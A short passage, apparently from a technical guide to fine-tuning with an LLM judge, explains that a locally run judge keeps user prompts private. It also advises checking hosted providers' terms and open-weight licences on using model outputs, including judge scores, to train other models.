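Privacy is another reason to run the judge locally. A hosted judge receives every prompt and every answer, or 256,000 answers over 500 steps in the example. If the prompts come from real users, the new manager's question might include her colleague's name and work record. Removing such details reduces the risk but may remove context that the judge needs. The provider of a hosted fine-tuning service already has the training data, so using its judge adds little exposure.

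Developers should also check the provider's terms before training begins. A contract may restrict the use of a model's outputs to train other models, and a score is an output even though it never appears in the student model's input. This could rule out a commercial judge that would otherwise be the best choice from another model family. Licences for open-weight models can contain restrictions too, so developers who run the judge locally also need to check.
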